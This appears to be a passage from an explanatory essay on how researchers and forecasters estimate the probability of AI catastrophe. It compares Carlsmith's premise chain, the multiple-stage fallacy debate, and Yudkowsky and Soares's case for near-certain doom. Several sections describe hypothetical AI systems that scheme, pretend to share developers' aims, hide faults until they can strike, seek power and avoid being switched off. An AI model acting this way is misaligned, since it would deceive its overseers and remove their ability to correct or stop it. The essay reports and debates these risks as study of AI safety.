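Soares thinks alignment only has to be too hard to solve in the time between one team having a sufficiently capable system and somebody using one without solving it. He does not assume that the problem is unprecedentedly hard. He can imagine a team finding that its system is planning to kill everyone, retraining it until the plans no longer show up, and carrying on. Carlsmith thought such a discovery would cause much more alarm. He also expected years of work with gradually stronger systems, during which researchers would learn from real failures.

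On disempowerment, Soares and Carlsmith disagree about what would happen after a disaster. Soares thinks that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so humanity would rarely get such a warning. He also expects people to waste any warning they do get. For example, he did not expect governments to respond to the coronavirus pandemic by banning research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though only a few academics defend that research. AI, by contrast, has the support of large companies. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to nuclear accidents as small as Three Mile Island. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could readily imagine research bans and threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares conceded that such an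 event might be enough, but thought it very unlikely to happen in that form.

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, and thought it about 42% likely that all three would be true, twice his 21%. Their final estimate was still far lower than his because they considered it very unlikely that the failures would lead to permanent disempowerment. The three sets of estimates give that premise probabilities of 5%, 40% and 95%. Much of the disagreement about the total is therefore about whether people could regain control after AI systems had begun to do serious harm.

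When the superforecasters estimated the whole chain directly, they gave 1%, five times the 0.2% in the table. The 0.2% comes from multiplying the group's median for each premise, and the product of those medians need not equal the median for the whole chain. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view. He found their written arguments unpersuasive, and he thought that whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe was largely a philosophical question, on which forecasting skill matters less.

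Rohin Shah, another reader, reached an estimate close to Carlsmith's. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he assigned his own probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. He was slightly more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies.

### How much the result depends on the inputs

Moderate changes to the probabilities of a few premises have a large effect on their product. Raising the probabilities of alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 55% each increases Carlsmith's result from 5.1% to 9.7%. Lowering both to 25% reduces it to 2.0%. Few people could defend choosing 40% over 25% or 55% for either premise, yet the highest result is almost five times the lowest. When Carlsmith used low and high values for all six premises, his results ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate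 moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which arguments he had been thinking about.

Alex Bates, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, included this uncertainty in the calculation. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an entry in a contest on AI forecasts, he replaced each single value with a distribution, a range of possible values with a probability for each. Analysts routinely do this in health economics, where he had worked. He searched two forums for models with explicit steps and probabilities and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it, so he kept the structure of Carlsmith's chain with small changes.

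Bates surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. He asked about catastrophe from out-of-control AI at any time after somebody invents AGI. Unlike Carlsmith's figures, his are therefore conditional on AGI being invented and have no end date. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%, while the average of the respondents' direct estimates was 23.2%. Bates then had a computer draw one value for each step from the spread of answers, multiply them and repeat this many times. His headline result was 1.6%, and more than half of the simulated results were below 3%.

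The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the mathematics of products, as a smaller example with invented numbers makes clear. Suppose that catastrophe needs three steps, and that each has a probability of either 90% or 10%, with both values equally likely and the steps independent. The average for each step is 50%, and three times over that gives 12.5%. But there are eight equally likely worlds:

| Steps with a probability of 90% | Number of worlds | Risk in each |
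|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The average over the eight worlds is still 12.5%, but seven of them are below it because a single unlikely step is enough to make the risk small. The one dangerous world, where every step is likely, contributes most of the average. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that funders should spend more on finding out whether we do. He still took the danger seriously, and wrote that he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried a 1.6% risk of killing him.

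The main objection is to using 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. Someone who does not know which of the eight equally likely worlds is real has to average the risks across all of them, which gives 12.5%. Most of the possible worlds can be fairly safe even when the overall risk is 12.5%. Bates's headline figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and then takes a root, so very small numbers affect it much more than they affect an ordinary average. In the example, the geometric mean is only 2.7%.

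A commenter on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, asked what could justify averaging over possible worlds in this way. Another replied that a geometric mean of odds is a good default, with exceptions, for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, and noted that Ord had argued against that default. Bates's data came from different people, which partly supports this defence. But he interpreted their answers as possible worlds, and for someone unsure which world is real, the ordinary average is the right one.

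Other readers objected that the structure of the chain was uncertain, and that allowing for other routes to catastrophe would probably raise the risk. Bates acknowledged that he had treated the structure as fixed. The example also assumes that the steps vary independently. If one unknown fact, such as how competent governments are, made all three steps likely or all three unlikely, the risk would be either 72.9% or 0.1%. Each step would still average 50%, but the overall risk would be 36.5%.

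## Whether multiplying steps makes the risk look too small

Soares's complaint that long chains of premises understate risk applies to more than Carlsmith's report, and Yudkowsky had already given the alleged error a name. The multiple-stage fallacy consists of making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages, giving each a probability and multiplying. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry on the idea, a person can do this to almost any proposition, including things that actually happen. Yudkowsky's charge contains three separate claims:

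- People give a later stage the probability it seems to have today, when they should give the probability it would have if every earlier stage had already happened.
- People avoid values near 100%, so every extra stage pulls the product down, even a stage that is almost certain.
- People overlook other routes to the same outcome, and so they multiply in stages that the outcome doesn't need.

He adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. He calls the whole style of reasoning "a doomed methodology" and advises against it.

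### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver thought Trump had to get through six stages: a free-for-all among the candidates, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of getting through each stage, and multiplying 50% six times gives about 1.6%.

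By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. Silver had given each of the two remaining stages a 50% chance, which implied 25%. Arbital allows that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. The 25% is harder to defend, because a candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and won early states is much stronger than the one Silver pictured then. Silver probably had the weaker candidate in mind when he estimated the last two stages.

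Replacing the 25% with 75% and leaving the first four stages at 50% raises the forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%. Even this increase may overstate the effect of the mistake, because the market price in March also reflected polls and results beyond the fact of passing four stages. Silver later wrote, in an article quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach 10% or 15%, he would have had to use the 75% and also give each of the first four stages 60–67%.

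Silver thought most of the problem might have been that his early forecasts weren't based on a statistical model. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes him on this and lists his later figures, which had risen to 12–13% by early January, before anyone had voted. A single nomination is also weak evidence against a method, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty.

Trump won enough delegates before the convention, so he never had to survive an endgame there. Arbital uses this as an example of a stage that wasn't necessary for the outcome. Removing it from Silver's chain would have raised the forecast only to 3.1%.

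### A jar of one colour

A jar of jelly beans shows the mistake about later stages in its purest form. All the beans in the jar are the same colour, and red, green and blue are equally likely. Someone who wants the probability of drawing 100 blue beans in a row might give each draw one third and multiply. The result is about 2 in 10⁴⁸, which is zero for every practical purpose. The correct answer is one third. Once the first bean turns out to be blue, the whole jar must be blue, and every later draw has a probability of 100%:

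1/3 × 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1/3

The same jar shows how avoiding extreme probabilities can make the answer too small. Suppose someone understands that the draws are linked but thinks nobody should be more than 95% sure of anything. If they give each of the 99 later draws 95%, the answer falls from 33% to 0.2%. Even with 99% for each, it falls to 12%. When stages share a cause, the correct probabilities for the later ones can be very close to 100%, and 95%, though it looks modest, is then a large error.

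No two steps towards an AI catastrophe are linked as tightly as the beans in the jar, but some are still linked. For example, if alignment turns out to be very hard, today's training methods are less likely to work, and better ones are less likely to arrive in time.

### Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6%

The charge came up again after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog disagreed with the book's near-certainty in a review. He listed five things that could prevent the catastrophe and estimated the chance that all five fail.

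| What prevents the catastrophe | Probability that it does, if nothing above has | Probability that nothing so far has |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI does something alarming and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligence is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

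The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI that kills or disempowers everyone. He puts the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so his p(doom) in the wider sense is around 10%. He doesn't find 2.6% reassuring either, and compares it to the risk of being a passenger in a car driven by an untrained ten-year-old, which he guesses is about 3%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the estimate was optimistic because of how it was structured. He accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes.

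Harms's best evidence concerns the two stages about alignment. Bentham's Bulldog expects better methods to succeed partly because AI can be trained with rewards and in many different environments. But by that stage, he has to assume that ordinary training of this kind has already failed. Harms calls this double counting and suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. The arithmetic stays the same, but it becomes obvious how optimistic it is to claim that if people build superintelligence, they will make it safe about nine times out of ten.

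A reader then pointed out that Harms had interpreted the stage about ordinary training too narrowly. Harms had mostly attacked training on human ratings of an AI system's answers, whereas Bentham's Bulldog seemed to mean present methods in general. Harms accepted that much of his criticism of that stage might fail. But the correction makes the double counting worse, because if the stage covers more methods, its failure leaves researchers fewer others to try.

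Harms also objected to a remark that taking "the outside view" on each step leaves considerable uncertainty. The outside view judges a case by how similar cases have gone, without looking at its details. Harms thinks that people who fall back on it partway through a chain of steps pick a number that feels modest. As an example, he imagines that humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. To someone who knows nothing about 2093, a 99% chance of surviving that year seems reasonable, but a hundred such years give a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. The modest-looking numbers make the risk high here because Harms has divided survival, rather than catastrophe, into steps.

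He mentions routes that the five stages omit, including a single power-hungry system among many safe ones, a gradual loss of human influence through economic competition, and dangers that nobody has thought of. He also mentions deliberate misuse, but Bentham's Bulldog had counted that separately in his 8%.

Harms multiplies steps himself when he disputes the 60% chance of a shutdown. For a shutdown to save humanity, he writes, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, and using that instead of 60% raises the final result from 2.6% to 4.4%. But the same objection can be made to Harms's own calculation. His steps are linked, since people who have united to stop a dangerous AI are more likely to support a ban. And in the version of the argument that both men agreed on,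 the ban only has to last until researchers solve alignment.

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He accepted that people can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages and being falsely modest about each one. But he pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they forget that every part of an argument has to be true and that the probabilities multiply. He said each of his probabilities already assumed that everything before it had failed. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because Trump was very likely to pass the later stages if he passed the first few, whereas a world with misaligned AI and no warning signs was still far from certain to end in disaster.

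Harms replied that a person can say "this assumes the earlier stages" and still not adjust enough. If the two alignment stages were as closely linked as the jelly beans, every better method would fail whenever ordinary training failed. The chance that researchers find a solution in time would then drop from 70% to zero, and the final result would rise to 8.6%. The truth presumably lies between the original estimate and 8.6%, so the double counting could have made the estimate up to about three times too low.

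### The case for multiplying

Nobody disputes the underlying formula. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

A LessWrong commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that equations that multiply the probabilities of successive stages are false. If each probability is truly conditional on the earlier stages, the product is exact however many stages there are.

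Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was a calculation by the programmer Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the calculation "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answered that all his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had said, and that he could see only one plausible route to revival. He also said that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He agreed that it's hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen. He also agreed that an early version of his model had so many categories of "other" that failure for unspecified reasons came to 75%.

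Kaufman thinks the method usually helps people because it makes them work through what has to happen. As evidence, he cites businesses that estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and buying something. He says multiplying the rates for the steps works much better than guessing the overall rate. However, a business can usually measure how many people complete each step or compare itself with others. Nobody can measure how often a trillion-dollar AI disaster leads to the loss of all human power, so his example supports the arithmetic more than guesses about AI.

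In the online discussion of Carlsmith's draft report, one commenter said that better forecasters often multiply steps when answering questions about world politics, although the longest chain he could remember using had four steps. He thought this helped because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. After a border clash, for example, they jump to the prospect of war without asking what would have to happen in between. Splitting the event into steps lowers the estimate, and in such cases the lower estimate is often more accurate.

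Responding to the charge in the same discussion, Carlsmith agreed that the fallacy was a real concern, but thought that refusing to split a claim up could hide how many things have to be true at once. He pointed to his three-premise version, which gives about the same result. This is only weak support, since he presumably had the longer calculation in mind when he chose the shorter version's values.

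He also invited critics to describe catastrophes that his premises missed and to say how likely they were. He had not heard of any that could plausibly make up more than two-thirds of the risk he was estimating. He doubted that people who rejected his 5% would accept his values for the individual premises and object only to multiplying them. Soares later gave higher values for all six premises, which supports that doubt.

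One commenter could not recall admired writers such as Nick Bostrom reaching an important insight through a six-step calculation. Carlsmith replied that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is easy to read as an argument with many steps. Bostrom doesn't put numbers on the steps, which leaves readers unsure how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

### Which mistake matters most

Writers on LessWrong who accept that estimates made by multiplying steps often go wrong disagree about why. AronT argued in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that people worry too much about routes to catastrophe that the stages leave out, and too little about links between the stages. AronT thinks most catastrophes of the kind Carlsmith describes satisfy nearly all of his five premises. The other combinations of true and false premises therefore add little to the risk, even though catastrophe could happen in any of the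 32 possible combinations.

AronT checked whether reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave one premise a high probability also gave high probabilities to the others. The six premises make 15 pairs, and the correlation was positive in 13 of them. If each pair were equally likely to come out positive or negative, at least 13 would be positive by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But the pairs aren't independent, and AronT warned readers to put almost no trust in the figure. Because the analysis compares different people, it suggests that a general attitude, such as expecting technology to change abruptly, affects someone's answers to several questions, but it doesn't show that anybody's probabilities for later premises were too low.

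AronT also gives a reason why people adjust too little even when they try. Somebody who loses money on Microsoft shares on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday, because they have been wrong three times, even if they have learned nothing new about Boeing. Similarly, if the early steps towards catastrophe happened when a sceptic had expected them not to, the people who predicted them would deserve more trust about the remaining steps. A sceptic who assigns probabilities to the whole chain today has to imagine having already been wrong about several steps in a row.

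AronT supports this with a mathematical result about idealised reasoners. If a simple process keeps producing statements and all of them so far have been true, the reasoner's confidence in the next one approaches 100%. The result applies as the number of statements grows without limit, so it gives little guidance on how far to trust someone after three or four correct predictions.

Other contributors put more weight on people's reluctance to use extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% for any step will give every ten-step event a probability of at most 11%. This problem overlaps with that of linked stages. As the jelly bean example shows, a probability near 100% is often correct because the stages are linked, and people who dislike such values will get the later stages wrong even if they have noticed the links.

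Even on Carlsmith's highest estimate of the routes outside his premises, counting them would only about double his 5%. One critic ridiculed his 80% for incentives as far too cautious, but raising it to 100% would increase the result only to 6.4%. The last three premises leave much more room for error. If serious damage, disempowerment and catastrophe were all certain once the first three premises were true, the result would be 20.8%, about four times his estimate. For this chain, at least, AronT seems right that the later conditional values matter most.

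### When the charge holds

The charge is fair when a critic can say which value is wrong and why. Harms does this by showing that Bentham's Bulldog uses the same evidence for two successive stages. Carlsmith's second thoughts about the disempowerment premise are another example, because he was considering the kind of adjustment that Yudkowsky says people fail to make.

A gap between the product of the steps and a direct estimate, such as the superforecasters' 0.2% and 1%, is also a warning sign. But even when both estimates come from the same person, the gap doesn't show which one is wrong.

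The same objection can apply to pessimists, since multiplying steps can also make success look too unlikely. Some of them argue that dozens of things will change when AI becomes more powerful than people, and that humanity can't expect to handle all of them correctly at the first attempt. With 24 changes and a 95% chance of handling each, the chance of handling them all is only 29%. But if one good method of alignment dealt with most of the changes together, success with one would make success with the others more likely, and 29% would be far too low. To get a 90% overall chance of success with 24 separate stages, a person would have to give each about 99.6%, which few people would feel comfortable doing.

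In other cases the charge only restates a disagreement about a premise. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70% chance of making superintelligence safe, so his estimate of the risk if somebody builds it can't exceed 30%, even if every later safeguard is certain to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe would be close to certain. To reach that conclusion, they have to show that he is wrong about ordinary training, because correcting the probabilities he gives to later steps isn't enough.

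The superforecasters may have put disempowerment at 5% because they pictured today's world, which is the mistake Yudkowsky describes. Or they may have pictured the aftermath of a trillion-dollar disaster and expected governments to crack down on AI, in which case they just disagree with Soares about politics.

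## The argument that catastrophe is nearly certain

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, as Carlsmith did, gives a p(doom) above 90% only if nearly every step is close to certain. Yudkowsky and Soares think the steps are that certain once somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. Yudkowsky listed his reasons in *AGI ruin* (2022), and the two made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Problem*, a shorter statement from the same year, MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

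That figure and the book's title are both conditional. "Anyone" covers every company and government, and "it" means superintelligence built with anything like today's technical understanding. As with Irving's 50%, the overall risk also depends on how likely people are to build such a system. Harms points out in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that Yudkowsky and Soares call the catastrophe an easy prediction but don't say the same about whether people will build superintelligence soon. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the largest companies would only delay the danger unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. MIRI now campaigns for a worldwide halt.

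Yudkowsky thinks safe superintelligence is possible. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised edition of his essay, he says that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build one in six months. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks researchers are not on course to achieve even that in the time they have.

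### The four premises

The argument starts from how developers make modern AI systems. They adjust the numbers inside a system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. The book's online material gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red, which might end up preferring red barns, smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but a far more capable system would act very differently depending on which it had.

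Yudkowsky's main evidence that training fails to give AI systems the intended goals is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet people ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and later invented junk food and contraception. He considers this the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence. He also argues that a system's abilities should carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour, because training corrects the mistakes that false beliefs cause, but a system with the wrong goal can score perfectly until its circumstances change.

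Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger whose 2.6% estimate Harms criticised, thinks this comparison is weak. Developers can anticipate new situations and train for them, whereas natural selection has no foresight. Natural selection also never selected creatures for caring about their genes as such. Harms agreed that foresight helps, but doubted that companies would prepare a system for technologies nobody has invented yet, and human ancestors were equally unprepared for condoms. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, makes the broader objection that the book relies on analogy and offers no theory that data could refute. Evolution shows that an optimising process can miss its target, but one case can't show that AI training will miss more than nine times in ten.

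The next premise is that an AI system could achieve most goals better without people. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to succeed if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off or change that goal. People use up land and energy, and they could build a rival system. MIRI compares our position to that of crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders clear away without having anything against it. This reasoning is strongest for goals that a system can always pursue further. A system whose only goal was to finish one modest task would gain much less from taking over the world. Harms works on designs of roughly this kind, but he expects companies to prefer the most effective agents they can get.

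Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that persuades somebody to mix mail-order proteins, which assemble into microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. He offers this as a lower limit on what superintelligence could do, not as a prediction.

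The last premise is that humanity gets no second attempt. Developers can learn from the failures of weak AI systems, as engineers normally do, but the first system capable of killing everyone has to be safe the first time they run it. Yudkowsky doubts that tests on weaker systems will reveal every problem, because a system with no real chance of taking over has not yet faced the choice of whether to try. He roughly estimates that half of the problems superintelligence will bring would appear only after systems had begun to hide their faults. One of those problems is a system that deliberately looks safer than it is, and with nothing else known, he guesses that it would appear about halfway through the sequence.

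How much this premise matters depends partly on how quickly AI improves. A LessWrong commenter on *The Problem* thought that three years of work with systems near human level would make the likelihood of a takeover much more complicated to analyse. For similar reasons, Carlsmith expected researchers to learn from real failures before the most dangerous systems existed.

For all four premises to hold with a probability above 90%, each would need a probability of about 97.4% on average, given the ones before it. Soares came close to this in his three-premise calculation. He gave two premises 95% each, which multiply to about 90%, assuming that people can build such systems at all.

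Some sympathetic readers are less certain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, thinks the book's thesis is probably true but is less confident than its authors. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

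### Predicting the end without the path

Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares separate hard calls from easy calls. Hard calls concern details that small changes could alter, such as which kind of AI becomes superintelligent or how it kills people, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how these will unfold. Easy calls concern where things end up regardless of the details. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt without knowing the path each molecule will take. Similarly, someone playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves.

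Yudkowsky and Soares admit great uncertainty about the probability of each branch of the tree, but they claim that doom is close to 100% likely in nearly every branch where somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. To use invented numbers, if those branches have a combined probability of 95% and a 98% chance of doom, and the remaining 5% has a 20% chance of doom, the total chance of doom is about 94%, however many branches make up the 95%.

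A critic therefore can't lower the estimate much by showing that one scenario, such as the one about microscopic machines, is far-fetched. If that scenario is impossible, its probability shifts to other scenarios, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect to end the same way. To lower the estimate, a critic has to show that a substantial share of the scenarios end differently.

Chess is good evidence that a stronger player wins without the weaker one knowing how. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, gives Stockfish an estimated rating of 3549 and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, 2853. By the standard rating formula, Carlsen could expect to score less than 2% of the points against it. But chess players start with equal pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers AlphaZero, another superhuman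 chess program, playing without its queen. If a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, losing the queen would lower AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should win easily. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows that greater skill doesn't guarantee victory from every position.

Humanity would control the armies, factories and power stations at the start of a conflict with AI. MIRI replies that the real world offers many more possible moves than a chessboard, and that a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could strike decisively. On this view, it could acquire the resources it lacked before anyone knew there was a conflict. Whether it could do so depends on how closely people were watching and how much it could build unnoticed, neither of which has a counterpart in chess.

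The comparison to chess supports the premise that superintelligence would win a conflict, but not the premise that its goals would conflict with ours. The rules of chess make the players opponents, and Stockfish plays to win because its programmers designed it to.

### Whether bad goals are probable because there are so many

MIRI supports that premise partly by arguing that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, so humanity is drawing from a lottery in which most tickets lose. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage from the book that also uses a lottery ticket, as an example of an easy prediction. Nobody knows which numbers will come up, but the buyer will almost certainly lose.

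The argument that catastrophe is nearly certain is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form as saying that if there are many more Xs than Ys, and nothing strongly favours the Ys, we should expect an X. Predicting that a lottery ticket will lose is safe because the organisers make every combination equally likely, but nobody has shown that AI training makes every possible goal equally likely.

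In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticized a counting argument in a report by Carlsmith on scheming. A scheming AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. According to the argument, schemers could have many different ultimate goals, while a non-schemer's motives must be harmless, so counting the possible goals seems to make a schemer the more likely result.

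Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would prove that AI systems can't learn anything general. A system that has learned to tell cats from dogs in one set of photographs could label 100 new ones in about 10³⁰ ways. If it picked one of these ways at random, its chance of getting at least 90 labels right would be about 1 in 65 quadrillion. Yet trained systems routinely do this well, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

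The probability of a bad goal is therefore the sum of the probabilities that training produces each of the bad ones:

P(bad goal) = Σ P(training produces goal g), over every bad goal g

The share of possible goals that are safe doesn't determine the probability that training produces a bad one. If only one goal in a million is safe, but training produces one of the safe goals 60% of the time, the probability of a bad goal is 40%.

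Carlsmith welcomed the criticism. He had relied mainly on a looser version of the counting argument, which doesn't treat every goal as equally likely. Since many kinds of goal could lead to scheming, he thought people should take the possibility seriously unless they had good evidence against it. One commenter agreed that the strict version failed and considered the looser one weak evidence too. Alex Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, attacked counting arguments in a memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He worried that unsound arguments were already influencing policy proposals in Washington.

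Another commenter defended the original expectation. Systems often used to memorise their examples and fail on new ones, and engineers had to invent ways to prevent this. Someone who predicted the problem before then would have been right. Developers may likewise learn to prevent scheming, but their success with a different problem doesn't show that they already have.

Belrose and Pope's criticism does not refute Harms's argument that the examples used to train AI systems contain people's mistakes and prejudices as well as their good judgement. If slaveholders had trained an AI by rating its answers, it would have learned to argue for slavery. A system can learn such a lesson well, apply it reliably to new cases, and still have the wrong values. Belrose and Pope's comparison shows that training can carry a pattern over to new situations, but not that the pattern is the one the developers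 wanted.

An experiment by the AI researcher Lauro Langosco and colleagues illustrates both sides. They trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ignored it and ran to the right. But placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made this mistake much less common. The developers knew which wrong goal to look for, whereas Yudkowsky claims that with superintelligence they would have to anticipate all the important ones.

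### One failure or many requirements

Defenders of high P(doom) estimates often say that a single failure is enough for doom, because survival requires many things to go right. Harms compares an alignment plan to computer security. If a customer has checked 90% of the code in a bank's software, their money may still be at risk, because a thief can look for a flaw in the other 10%. MIRI similarly argues that a superintelligence could attempt a takeover in several ways at once and would need only one to succeed.

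Opponents can argue instead that doom has many requirements. In Bentham's Bulldog's estimate, humanity loses control only if five separate safeguards fail. As with the multiple-stage fallacy, the number of requirements proves nothing until someone explains how they are connected.

Suppose there are five safeguards, each with an independent 50% chance of working. Humanity has a 97% chance of surviving if any one of them is enough, but only a 3% chance if all five have to work.

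A realistic assessment would consider both what survival requires and what catastrophe requires. Bentham's Bulldog treats better alignment methods as one backup among several, but Harms argues that this backup has many requirements of its own: the methods have to work, developers have to find them in time, and every important company has to use them even if they make its products slower or more expensive. A takeover attempt, in turn, might have to go undetected through every stage of its preparation. Since both outcomes have requirements, neither man can reach his conclusion just by counting them.

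### Risk that builds up over time

Yampolskiy, whose headline figures are 99.9% and 99.999999%, argues that superintelligence would have to be controlled forever, which he compares to building a perpetual motion machine. Developers may keep the next few models safe, but AI systems will keep improving and encountering new situations and malicious users, and one sufficiently bad failure would be irreversible.

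The standard formula for repeated risks shows why time matters so much. If the risk of catastrophe is p in every year that humanity reaches, the probability of at least one catastrophe within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance of surviving one year, and raising it to the power n gives the chance of surviving all of them. For any constant p above zero, the probability of catastrophe approaches 100% as n grows. However, p may change from year to year, and this can make an enormous difference:

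| Yearly risk | Total over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% at first, halving each year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the last row, the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year. It never reaches zero, but the risks for all years add up to only 2%, so humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely.

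Yearly risk therefore accumulates to near-certainty only if it stays high enough for long enough. A constant risk would have to be 6.7% a year to reach 99.9% within a century, and about 17% a year to reach 99.999999%. Over an unlimited period, any constant risk above zero would make catastrophe certain. But extinction by asteroid would also be certain eventually if its yearly chance never changed, and that is no reason to expect it soon.

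The risk from AI could fall if researchers learned how to build safe systems, or if the first safe systems helped protect people from later ones. It could also rise as the technology spreads. Yudkowsky suggests that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also reduces the total. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be always zero or always 2%. The average is 1%, but the total over a century is 43%, compared with 63% for a known yearly risk of 1%, because in half of the cases no risk accumulates. Each year of survival should also make this person somewhat more confident that the true risk is zero.

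### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

Harms says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares became so pessimistic by spending years looking for solutions and finding none. He describes the book as an introduction for the general public, and thinks that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error. Readers can't examine those years of work themselves, so if they adopt the authors' confidence, they are trusting the authors' judgement.

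Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should be wary of trusting Yudkowsky's judgement on this question too much. He called Yudkowsky's record of predicting technological risks mixed at best, and thought Yudkowsky tended to hold dramatic views too confidently. As a young man, Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction, and that his own team could build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would advance in a sudden jump, a view Yudkowsky had defended in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He added that Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as almost decisive when they still had important gaps.

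Several readers thought this selection was unfair. One objected that Garfinkel had listed only failures under a title that promised a balanced assessment. Another credited both Yudkowsky and Hanson with recognising AI's importance long before most people did. The same reader said Garfinkel shouldn't have listed Yudkowsky's view on whether AI progress would be gradual beside two forecasts that had clearly failed, because researchers still disagreed about that question.

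Garfinkel defended his use of old examples by arguing that it is easier to tell how old forecasts turned out. He also wrote that Yudkowsky could be an unusually original thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

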